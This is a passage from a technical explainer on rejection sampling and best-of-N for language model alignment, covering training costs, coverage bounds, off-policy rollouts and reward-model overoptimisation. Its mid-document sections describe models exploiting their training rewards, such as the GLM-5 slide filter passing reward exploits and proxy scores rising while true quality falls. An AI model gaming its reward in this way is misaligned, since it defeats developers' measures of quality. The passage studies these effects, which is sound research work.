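Cascade reward sampling took 68 per cent less time than best-of-20 on the first model and 80 per cent less on the second. TreeBoN, which combines best-of-N with a tree search over segments, took 59 and 73 per cent less time, so most of the gain comes from working in segments, which both methods do.

Judging by the times, the draws also ran one after another. Best-of-20 took 141 seconds per response, or about 0.055 seconds per call. If all 20 draws ran in parallel, a 128-token response would take about 7 seconds, compared with 45 for cascade reward sampling. Li and colleagues describe batching their method as an open problem, because segments end at different places in different responses. Cascade reward sampling saves computation, but it could easily be slower for the user on hardware that can run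 20 draws in parallel.

When sampling is more efficient, a trained model must produce more answers before training saves model calls overall. Best-of-20 on Llama-7B uses about 20 times as many calls as a single plain response, and cascade reward sampling uses about 7 times as many. If the 6.4 million training samples are ordinary generations, training saves calls after 334,000 answers compared with best-of-20, and after 1.1 million compared with cascade reward sampling. The second figure is lower if the developer also uses cascade reward sampling to produce the training data.

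### Steering the draws towards high reward

All the methods so far draw from an unchanged language model. Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, change the proposal while working on a single prompt. Just before a language model computes its next-token probabilities, it produces a vector of numbers called the pre-logits. Their method, AISP, adds random noise to this vector and learns which noise leads to high reward:

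1. Generate 32 responses, each with its own sequence of normally distributed noise.
2. Score the responses and give each one a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, with a correction for how far the noise has already moved from its starting distribution.
3. Set the mean of the noise to the weighted average of the 32 noise sequences.
4. Repeat with noise centred on the new mean, and after 32 rounds return the best response found.

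This applies DPG's adaptive importance sampling to one prompt without updating the model's parameters. Nothing it learns carries over to the next prompt.

Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-1,024, which uses the same number of responses, on 12 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. AISP had the higher mean reward in all 12, although several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models, the mean reward on one dataset was −2.38 for best-of-1,024 and −1.39 for AISP. Kanai and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 40 per cent, but the percentage means little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. For that combination, GPT-4 preferred AISP's response in 51 per cent of comparisons and best-of-1,024's in 42 per cent. With the same two models on the other dataset, it preferred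 each method's response in 41 per cent.

AISP is worse than best-of-N in the first few rounds but overtakes it later, so it suits large compute budgets. Each round takes 7.75 seconds, 1 per cent longer than the 7.68 seconds for an ordinary batch of 32 draws, but the rounds have to run in sequence. A single user would wait about four minutes for 32 rounds. The delay matters less for bulk work, because a server can process several prompts together, with fewer responses to each per round. In a test with four prompts at a time and eight responses each, AISP took 37 per cent longer per prompt than best-of-32, because every batch had to wait for its longest prompt. Sorting the prompts by length first cut this overhead to 8 per cent.

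### How developers use rejection sampling

Released models have mostly used rejection sampling to make training data, so the extra compute is used once, during training, rather than on every request. Sun and colleagues say that fine-tuning on best-of-N responses played a key role in aligning Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). Liu and colleagues cite experiments with up to 100 samples per prompt in the Llama 2 report and up to 32 in the RAFT paper, so RSO's 64 was not unusual for its time. Llama 2's developers also combined rejection sampling with PPO.

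The same combination appears in 2026, in varying order. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report for that model, describes a specialist for making presentation slides. Its developers used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, and then filtered the model's output with the same reward functions for another round of fine-tuning. Sampling after reinforcement learning takes less compute per accepted example, but a filter built from the training rewards also passes any output that exploits them, and the report shows examples of such exploits. A further step masks parts of the training examples to deal with slide decks that have defects on only a few pages. Human evaluators preferred the finished model's slides to those of GLM-4.5 in 67.5 per cent of comparisons, but this figure reflects the whole procedure, not the filtering alone.

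*Learn from Move* (2026) trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, using rejection sampling before reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling supplied the supervision for 33,353 fine-tuning trajectories, which record the cursor moves an agent makes to reach a target. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then trained the fine-tuned model on 10,000 different instructions, with eight attempts at each. One pass through those instructions takes 80,000 new generations, which, unlike the fine-tuning data, come from the model as it changes.

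*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on agents that write weather reports, gives the most detailed account of a filter. An attempt qualifies only if a verifier gives the answer full credit, the agent has called the tool that the question requires, and the output is correctly formatted. An attempt with a code error can still qualify if the agent fixes the error. The developers keep at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. The limit stops easy questions from dominating the data, and the preference for short attempts reduces the compute the trained model uses for later answers. That preference also means that the data no longer follow the hard target, since a short correct attempt is more likely to be selected than a long one.

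The model with 4 billion parameters met the verifier and tool requirements in 31.7 per cent of attempts, or once every 3.2 attempts on average. The model with 27 billion met them in 55.0 per cent, or once every 1.8. A token from the larger model takes nearly seven times as much computation, so each of its successes takes about four times as much computation if the attempts are equally long. The developers tested each model with fine-tuning alone, reinforcement learning alone, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning ran for three passes.

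DeepSeek moved towards distribution matching with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It trained separate specialists for different domains with fine-tuning and then GRPO, as it had for its previous model, but used on-policy distillation in place of the single reinforcement learning run that had mixed the domains. In on-policy distillation, a model writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Because the target is the teacher's distribution, whose next-token probabilities are available directly, the model can learn from every response, and the developer doesn't have to draw many and discard most.

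## How many samples training needs

Training takes a fixed amount of work, T, which starts with generating responses to learn from. The number needed depends on whether the responses all come from the reference model, as in RSO, or from the latest version of the model in each round, as in reinforcement learning.

### One large step or several small ones

Suppose the target makes some responses a million times more likely than the reference model does, so M is a million. Exact rejection sampling in a single round then takes a million draws on average for each accepted sample. Staged sampling uses a series of intermediate targets, and the model trained in each round becomes the proposal for the next. If each round multiplies a response's probability by at most ten, six rounds can reach a factor of a million, and each round takes ten draws on average per accepted sample. With 1,000 accepted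 samples per round, the single round needs about a billion draws, while the six rounds need about 60,000 in total.

For the exponential target, the developer can always get suitable intermediate targets by lowering β a little in each round. The highest-scoring response has the largest ratio in every round, so the rounds' values of M multiply to exactly the M of the whole step.

The extra training adds little compute by comparison. If training on one sample takes as much compute as three generations, as before, six rounds take the equivalent of 78 generations for each sample in a round's training set, while a single round takes 1,000,003. When M is only ten, splitting the step in two saves almost nothing (12.3 against 13), so several rounds make sense only when the target is far from the reference model.

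A coin example shows how the rounds build on each other. Suppose a response is 20 coin tosses, the reward is the number of heads, and the model's only adjustable parameter is the probability of heads, which starts at 50 per cent. The probability of 20 heads in a row is then about one in a million, so a first batch of 10,000 draws has only a 1 per cent chance of containing that sequence. But the sequences accepted in the first round average 11.2 heads instead of 10, and training on them raises the parameter to 56 per cent. After six rounds it reaches 99.8 per cent, and the model produces 20 heads in a row 95 per cent of the time.

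### Where the argument breaks down

If only 20 heads in a row earned a reward, the intermediate targets could still be defined, but the first would differ from a fair coin only in making that sequence ten times more likely. A thousand accepted samples would almost certainly not include it, so they would look like ordinary coin tosses and the model would learn nothing. The six rounds worked under the earlier reward because 12 heads scored higher than 10, which let the model move towards 20 in steps.

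Verifiers for mathematics and code often give this second kind of reward. At a pass rate of 0.001, about 6 per cent of batches of 64 responses contain a success. If training raises the pass rate to 0.01, about 47 per cent do. Fresh samples greatly speed up learning after the first successes, but those successes have to come from something else, such as much heavier sampling or easier prompts that teach a useful skill.

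The argument also depends on the model learning each round's target accurately. If training makes the best response only five times more likely per round instead of ten, six rounds give a factor of 15,625, and it takes nine to reach a million. Extra rounds can make up for that shortfall, but lost variety is harder to recover. Suppose two answers start out equally good and equally likely, and each round accidentally doubles the odds of one relative to the other. After six rounds the odds are 64 to 1, and a reward filter won't correct them because it accepts each answer with the same probability.

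*BRiTE* (2025) relates fine-tuning with a pass/fail filter to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for models with hidden variables. Rejection sampling finds reasoning that leads to a correct answer, and fine-tuning fits the model to it. In exact expectation-maximisation, no round can lower the likelihood, which for a single prompt is the pass rate. This guarantee doesn't require an accurate fit, so a model that can't represent the hard target can keep improving after the first round. Repeated rounds move the model towards the highest pass rate it can reach, while a single round from the reference model minimises the forward KL from a fixed target. The two procedures can therefore end with different models even with unlimited samples.

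### Coverage and exploration

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove how the number of samples needed depends on the reference model. The reward they study is the model's own log-probability for a complete response. Their goal, which they call sharpening, is a model that directly returns the most likely response, y*(x). Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't generally find this response, so the developer has to search for it by sampling.

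Their measure of difficulty is the coverage coefficient

C_cov = E_x[ 1 / π_ref(y*(x)|x) ]

C_cov is the expected number of draws needed to see the best response, y*, averaged over prompts. For a single prompt, it equals the coefficient in Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper on best-of-N if the target puts all its probability on y*. A few hard prompts can account for most of the average. If the best response has a probability of 0.1 on 99 per cent of prompts and one in a million on the rest, C_cov is about 10,010.

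A model counts as sharpened if it gives y* a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. The simplest method draws N responses to each of n prompts from the reference model and fine-tunes on the most likely one. Up to constants, it needs this many responses in total:

n × N ≈ C_cov log|Π| log(1/δ) / (δ ε²)

|Π| is the number of different models that training could produce. At most a fraction ε of prompts can need more than C_cov/ε draws on average to produce the best response, since otherwise the average over all prompts would exceed C_cov. For the other prompts, N = (C_cov/ε) log(2/δ) draws are enough to keep the probability of missing the best response to at most δ/2. The model also has to learn a rule that works on new prompts, which takes about log|Π|/(δε) training prompts. With C_cov = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.25, N is about 2,100, ignoring constants.

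Huang and colleagues also prove that, for some classes of models, any method that draws a fixed number of responses per prompt from the reference model needs at least C_cov log|Π|/ε² responses in total, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning on the best of N is therefore close to optimal among such methods when δ is a constant. A constant δ is enough in practice, because picking the most likely token at each step finds y* once its probability is above one half.

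Varying the number of draws by prompt avoids the lower bound and reduces 1/ε² to 1/ε, because easy prompts can stop early instead of using the N draws that hard prompts need. Stopping early is safe when the reward is likelihood. If the best response so far has probability π_ref, a more likely one would probably have appeared within a few times 1/π_ref draws. With a trained reward model, the rewards seen so far don't show whether a better response has yet to appear.

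Huang and colleagues then replace fine-tuning with a method related to DPO that fits the model's log ratios to differences in reward. It uses only two responses per prompt but many more prompts, and the total number of samples still grows with coverage and 1/ε². The labelled responses must also cover every model that training might produce, and the best response must be at least 1 + γ times as likely as any other. The total grows as 1/γ², which is a factor of 10,000 when the best response is only 1 per cent more likely than the next. In this analysis, a reinforcement learning objective does not reduce the number of samples needed as long as they come from the fixed reference model.

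XPO draws responses from the learner's current model and gives the learner a bonus for trying responses whose reward is uncertain. The number of samples it needs depends on a measure of how much exploration the class of models requires, instead of on C_cov. For models in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of d known features plus a constant, this measure grows roughly in proportion to d, while C_cov can grow exponentially with d. When it does, fine-tuning on the best of N needs exponentially many samples, but XPO doesn't.

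The saving depends on inferring the value of responses that the model has never drawn. This is possible when each head in the coin example is rewarded, but not when only 20 heads in a row are. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration measure can be as large as the coverage requirement in the worst case. The usual forms of PPO and GRPO draw fresh samples but have no bonus for uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

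Coverage wasn't a problem in their own experiments, which used small models of the time. Most of the models produced a correct answer to most questions within 50 draws, although some tasks were multiple-choice or true/false, where 50 guesses would usually include the right answer. One round of fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on the most likely of 50 responses raised its accuracy by 19 per cent on a competition mathematics benchmark and by 2 per cent on a school mathematics benchmark, compared with picking the original model's most likely token at each step. Sampling without training achieved most of its gain within 10 to 20 draws, so repeated rounds of fine-tuning could save little sampling.

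### Counting preference pairs

Human labels can be scarcer than generated responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) analyses how many preference pairs a model needs. It assumes an ideal model, p, whose probabilities determine what people prefer:

P(a preferred to b) = p(a|x)^γ / ( p(a|x)^γ + p(b|x)^γ )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of γ log p. (This γ is unrelated to the margin above.) The aim is to recover p, so the definition of the target, unlike that of π*, doesn't involve the reference model.

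The paper derives three training methods and proves that the forward KL from the ideal model shrinks in proportion to 1/n for each of them, where n is the number of labelled pairs. Twice as many pairs therefore halve the bound on the error. For a method close to DPO, the bound is proportional to

C_Π log|Π| / (γ² n)

where C_Π measures how well the labelled responses cover the differences between possible models. For reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, with an added term for entropy, the bound is

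log|Π| / n + C_R log|R| / (γ² n)

where |R| is the number of possible reward models and C_R is their coverage. Poor coverage now multiplies only the difficulty of learning the reward. Suppose log|Π| is 1,000, log|R| is 50, both coverage values are 20, and γ is 0.5. The first bound is then 80,000/n and the second 5,000/n, so reinforcement learning would need a sixteenth as many pairs for the same guarantee. The model in training learns from its own responses, and only the reward model has to generalise from the fixed set that people labelled.

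The saving is in labels, since n doesn't include the responses generated during reinforcement learning. The saving also requires rewards to be easier to learn than policies. The hidden constants grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. Comparing two upper bounds also doesn't prove that one method is better.

The paper's experiments only partly agree with the theory. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human reference 55.6 per cent of the time, compared with 59.0 per cent for the new method close to DPO and 84.0 per cent for reinforcement learning. The third method, preference distillation, trains the model to reproduce the reward model's predicted preferences between pairs of responses. It reached 83.9 per cent, although its basic guarantee is no better than that of the method close to DPO. The large gain came with the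 reward model, and reinforcement learning scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than distillation.

### What rejected responses are worth

At a pass rate of 0.2, filtered fine-tuning uses one in five generated responses and discards the rest. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how much the discarded responses could contribute to training. In each iteration, they took 1,024 mathematics problems and drew four responses to each for RAFT and for GRPO. Both methods learned from fresh samples, so the comparison is about how they handled the wrong answers.

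RAFT trains only on correct answers. REINFORCE gives correct answers a weight of +1 and wrong ones −1. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for answers to the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and 16 responses per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
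|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

RAFT++ corrects for stale samples. Each iteration updates the model several times from one batch, so the later updates use responses from a slightly older version of the model. RAFT++ weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model generated it, and clips that ratio when it moves too far from 1. The correction added 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for LLaMA, which brought RAFT++ within a point of GRPO even though it uses no negative examples. Weighting without clipping did worse than plain RAFT.

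Iterative DPO reached 48.8 per cent on Qwen, below RAFT. In the RSO experiments, training on pairs had beaten RAFT by a wide margin, though RAFT ran for only one round. The tasks differ too much to show which is better in general, but the earlier result doesn't carry over to repeated sampling with a verifier.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Its entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, had fallen quickly. Some of that fall is inevitable as wrong answers disappear, and exact filtering would leave the relative odds of the correct answers unchanged. But with four draws per problem, chance can change those odds. If a model uses two correct approaches equally often, all four draws use the same one an eighth of the time, and fine-tuning on them makes the other approach rarer. Lowering the probability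 of a wrong answer tends to do the opposite, since it frees probability for every other answer, including correct ones that weren't in the batch.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that negative examples preserve exploration, but one of their tests suggests that raising the upper clipping limit can also do so. When they raised it from 0.2 to 0.28 on LLaMA, the entropy of RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, stayed steadier and its later results improved.

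Problems on which all four responses are wrong harm REINFORCE training, because REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four without any indication of what would be better. Removing these problems from the batch improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, while removing problems with four correct responses had little effect. GRPO ignores both kinds of problem, because every response's reward equals the average and so gets a weight of zero. Reinforce-Rej, which is REINFORCE with both kinds removed, matches GRPO's accuracy.

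This filtering can't fully explain GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE, though Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the advantage to it. Their ablation includes a version of REINFORCE that only subtracts the average reward for each problem. That version gives zero weight to the same all-wrong and all-correct groups, yet it didn't improve the reward and moved further from the starting model. The way a method weights the remaining responses must matter as well.

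Filtering by group also increases the number of generations needed. Reinforce-Rej discards a problem if its sampled responses are all correct or all wrong. With four responses per problem, it uses 59 per cent of problems at a pass rate of 0.2, 19 per cent at 0.05 and 0.4 per cent at 0.001. Wrong answers are most useful as a contrast to a correct answer to the same problem, but on the hardest problems there is usually no correct answer among the responses.

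### Rollouts from another model

When generating fresh samples takes too much computation, a smaller model could generate them. In *Jackpot*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that generating responses, or rollouts, often accounts for 80 per cent of the computation in reinforcement learning. They train a model with 8 billion parameters on solutions written by a model with 1.7 billion. This works only if the small model can solve some of the problems. Its token probabilities also differ from the large model's, which makes training unstable.

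Rejection sampling can reduce that mismatch. The target is the large model's current distribution over the next token, p, and the proposal is the small model's, q. Acceptance doesn't depend on reward. Exact rejection sampling would reject almost every sample, because in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens some rare token usually has an enormous ratio of p to q.

Jackpot uses budgeted rejection sampling, which Verine and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer chooses a constant λ, smaller than the largest ratio, and accepts a token with probability

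min( 1, p / (λq) )

This is the same cap as in rejection sampling with too low a guess for the maximum reward. Here is an example with three tokens and λ = 1, the value that Chen and colleagues recommend:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Small model, q | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Probability of acceptance | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of accepted tokens | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
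| Remaining weight | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The rule accepts 70 per cent of tokens and reduces the forward KL from 0.28 to 0.06 nats. An exact match would need λ = 2, which would accept only half of the tokens. Rejection removes tokens that the small model overproduces but can't add the ones it underproduces, so importance weights correct the remaining mismatch. Without rejection, those weights would range from 0.25 to 2. Rejection narrows that range, which makes training less noisy.

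Accepting each token with probability a = min(1, p/(λq)) gets as close to the target p in forward KL as any rule with the same acceptance rate can. The acceptance rate is the average of a under the proposal q. When it is fixed, the divergence depends on a only through the average of log a under p, and is smallest when that average is largest. Raising a for one token increases the average of log a at rate p/a and the acceptance rate at rate q. At the optimum, the ratio of these rates, p/(aq), is the same for every token with a below 1. Calling that ratio λ gives a = p/(λq), with a set to 1 for any token where this would exceed 1.

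When Jackpot rejects a token, it leaves the token in the text and excludes it from the loss. This saves the computation of regenerating the text, but every later token still follows text that the small model wrote, including the rejected tokens. The method therefore corrects the choice of each token but not the distribution of contexts the large model trains on. To limit this mismatch, Chen and colleagues also train the small model to increase the reward and to imitate the large model.

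The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. The middle column shows the main alternative, which combines imitation by the small model with capped importance weights.

| Small model → large model | Large model's own rollouts | Capped weights | Jackpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B | 63.90% | 60.45% | 62.75% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B → 4B | 80.82% | 73.65% | 80.52% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B → 8B | 79.50% | 76.45% | 82.65% |

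Jackpot came within about a point of ordinary training in two cases and did better in the third, though the scores have no error bars. Chen and colleagues describe the compute savings as potential. As a rough estimate, if generation takes 80 per cent of the compute and scales with the number of parameters, generating with the 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of the 8-billion one would reduce the total to about 40 per cent of the original, including the small model's own training. Training can still collapse after about 300 updates, and the largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Jackpot gave no consistent improvement where simpler corrections already work, as with rollouts from a compressed version of the same model.

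### Old rollouts against fresh ones

The ICLR version of Chen and colleagues' paper focuses on how much stale samples affect training. The model generates a large batch of responses and is then updated 64 or 128 times on that batch, so most updates use responses from an older version of the model. When every update used fresh samples, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a best MATH-500 score of 81.55 per cent within its first 30,000 training examples.

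| Updates per batch | PPO clipping | No clipping | Jackpot, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 71.15% | 79.50% | 80.05% |
| 128 | 60.20% | 19.10% | 80.00% |

With standard clipping, stale samples lower the score by 10 points at 64 updates per batch and by 21 points at 128. Clipping limits how far the model can move from the version that wrote the responses, and removing it accounts for most of Jackpot's gain at 64. At 128, training with neither clipping nor rejection fails, so Jackpot's gain there depends on rejection. The middle column needs some caution because the two versions of the paper report the same numbers for it but describe the method differently, and one describes it as a form of capped importance weighting.

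Stale samples seem to slow learning more than they limit the final result. In another comparison, with no stated limit on the number of examples, the clipped run with 64 updates per batch and the fresh run both reached 81.55 per cent. Fresh sampling was not always stable either, since the 4-billion-parameter run that used it crashed at 30,000 examples.

These comparisons use equal numbers of examples, but not equal computation. Large batches use the hardware better, and Chen and colleagues report more than twice the throughput of fresh sampling, though elsewhere in the same paper they claim a speedup of more than four times. Jackpot's own calculations add less than 3 per cent. If the stale run had twice the throughput, the fresh run would have seen only about 15,000 examples by the time the stale run finished its 30,000, so the fresh run's 1.5-point lead at equal examples could easily disappear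 at equal computation.

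## When the reward model is wrong

Reward models sometimes score a response too high, and any method that favours high scores also favours these responses. The comparison so far has ignored these errors by treating a higher reward as a better answer.

Suppose that one response in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model scores it 5 points above the others, which all score the same. Best-of-10 returns the bad response about 1 per cent of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63 per cent. The target π* at β = 0.5 gives it a probability of 96 per cent. Sampling exactly from π*, or training a model to match it perfectly, would therefore do far worse here than best-of-N with a small N.

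The size of the reward model's error affects the target but not best-of-N. Best-of-N returns the bad response half the time at N = 693, whether that response's reward lead is 5 points or 50. The target gives it half the probability when β equals the lead divided by log 999, which is 0.72 for a lead of 5 and 7.2 for a lead of 50.

When the reward model is wrong, a badly calibrated rejection sampler can be safer than an exact one. For example, the reward model might give a high score to a bad response that appears once in 1,000 draws, and the same ordinary score to everything else. A developer who estimates r_max from 20 draws will miss the bad response 98 per cent of the time and set r_max to the ordinary score. The sampler then accepts every draw, so the bad response still comes up only once in 1,000, whereas an exact sampler would return it more often.

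### Proxy and gold rewards

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while true quality falls. Measuring it requires many judgements of true quality, which are expensive to get from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning then used only the proxy's score, while the gold score measured whether the responses were really improving.

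The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and change smoothly with the size of the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000.

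The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws, while losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion draws. Best-of-N can pass its peak in practice, but the number of draws becomes impractical long before the whole gain is lost.

In reinforcement learning, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the KL of best-of-N grows only with log N. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare how hard the two methods have optimised. They looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning had a lower gold score at first and later reached a higher peak than best-of-N.

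Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect on true quality resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty that defines π* protects against a faulty reward model only by limiting how far training goes.

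Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in quality is a fixed share of the gain in proxy score:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the proxy's error is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 per cent of the gain in proxy score is a real gain in quality, however high the score goes. Quality can fall only if the errors are related to quality or have a less benign distribution. Gao and colleagues suspect that optimisation takes responses outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers won in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

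Larger proxies and more preference data both improved the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the model being optimised mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.

These experiments used the GPT-3 family and a gold standard that was itself a reward model, so they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found a similar fall in quality with a newer model, Olmo-2 1B. They used prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, and a language model judged true quality. Best-of-N got worse at large N when the reward model was weak.

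### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, based on a simple selection problem. The true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and M_c is the number of comparisons in the training data. Then no method with a KL budget of K can gain more than

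σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM_c) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound has two parts because two things can run out. A KL of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data, meanwhile, cover at most 2M_c responses and contain no information about the rest, and the best of n normal draws exceeds the mean by about σ√(2 log n).

More data therefore raises the bound slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the part of the bound that depends on the data by only 37 per cent. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can achieve a gain of the same order, with √M_c inside the logarithm. In this model, the largest useful N for best-of-N should therefore grow at a rate between √M_c and M_c.

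They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they found the peak gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. As the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the smallest proxy's peak scores closely followed a straight line in √(log M_c), with an R² of 0.992. A line in log M_c fitted almost as well (0.990), and a line in M_c fitted badly (0.571). With noisy labels, log M_c fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(log M_c) did. The results are therefore strong evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but weaker evidence for the square root.

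Reweighting by exp(r/β) gave the same pattern as best-of-N. That test reweighted a pool of 8,192 existing responses per prompt and trained no model, so its result applies to the target distribution rather than to any training method. Finding the peaks also required using the gold score to choose N or β. A developer who can't measure true quality may stop well before or after the peak.

### What best-of-N can guarantee

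Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on best-of-N, ask how much true reward a method can secure for a given amount of error in the reward model. They measure the error by its mean square over ordinary responses:

ε² = E_{y~π_ref}[ ( r(x,y) − r*(x,y) )² ]

where r* is the true reward. The other quantity they need is the coverage coefficient C (the average ratio of target to reference probability), with a good policy that the method tries to match as the target. Regret is the good policy's mean true reward minus the method's.

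Provably, no method can guarantee a regret below ¼ √C ε, however many samples it draws, because the reward model's average error can be small even when its error on one response is large. A response with probability p can have an error of ε/√p without pushing the mean squared error above ε². For a policy that always returns this response, C is 1/p, so the error on it equals √C ε.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N's regret is at most

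R_max C / N + √N ε

where all rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the good policy's. The second term rises because of a general inequality: under any policy, the average error is at most ε times the square root of that policy's own coverage coefficient. For best-of-N, which can multiply no probability by more than N, this coefficient is at most N.

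The opening example comes close to this limit. If the bad response has the same true reward as the others, ε is 0.16. The inequality then limits the average error of best-of-1,000 to 5 points, and the actual average is 3.2.

The table shows the trade-off for C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1.

| N | R_max C / N | √N ε | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
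| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two terms are equal when N is (R_max C/ε)^(2/3), and the regret is then proportional to ε^(2/3). A reward model ten times more accurate therefore reduces this bound by a factor of only 4.6, while the limit that applies to every method falls by a factor of ten. Huang and colleagues prove that for any choice of N, there are cases where the regret of best-of-N is at least proportional to ε^(2/3), so a tighter analysis could not improve the exponent.

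Best-of-N does better when the good policy never makes an answer much more likely than the reference model does. If M is the largest ratio of the good policy's probability to the reference model's, setting N to M times a logarithmic factor gives a regret of about √M ε, which is close to the best possible when M is close to C. M equals C for the hard target, where every correct answer has the same ratio. For exponential targets, M can be exponentially larger than C, and the guarantee is then of little use.

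### Rejection sampling towards a safer target

N has two jobs in best-of-N. Raising it finds better responses, but it also increases exposure to the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues separate the two by sampling from the target with linear weights, max(0, (r − λ)/β). Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the λ that makes the average weight over these responses equal to 1.
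3. Run rejection sampling with these weights and with M = (R_max − λ)/β. If it accepts nothing in N draws, return one further draw.

β now controls how far the method trusts the reward model, and N only has to be large enough for steps 2 and 3 to work.

The chi-squared penalty behind the linear weights is (C − 1)/2, where C is the policy's own coverage coefficient, so it directly penalizes the quantity that limits the average error, which a KL penalty does not. In the opening example at β = 0.5, moving 96 per cent of the probability to the bad response raises the mean score by 4.8 points. The KL penalty subtracts only 3.2 points, while the chi-squared penalty would subtract 229.

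β means something different in each penalty, so comparing them at the same β is unfair. A fairer test is to take methods that raise the mean reward by a similar amount in the four-response example, add a faulty response E with a probability of 0.001 and a score of 8, and compare the results.

| Method | Mean reward without E | Average draws with E | Probability of returning E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 | 1.51 | 3 | 0.3% |
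| Linear weights, β = 1 | 1.54 | 8.2 | 0.8% |
| Exponential weights, β = 1.26 | 1.54 | 190 | 19% |

Up to constants, InferenceTimePessimism's regret is at most

√C ε + βC + ε²/β

once N is larger than R_max/β by a logarithmic factor. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C ε, which matches the limit for any method. With the values in the earlier table (C = 10, ε = 0.01), β is 0.003 and each term is 0.03. This takes at least 316 draws, compared with 100 for best-of-N at its best setting.

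The bound doesn't depend on N, so drawing more samples can't weaken the guarantee. Actual performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees. The right β depends on C and ε, which a developer doesn't know.

The experiments support the claim about extra draws more strongly than the claim about higher quality. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N with the weakest reward model rose and then fell as N grew, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising. The table gives the gain in accuracy over the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, in per cent.

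| Task | Method | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma (2B) | Llama (3B) | Armo (7B) |
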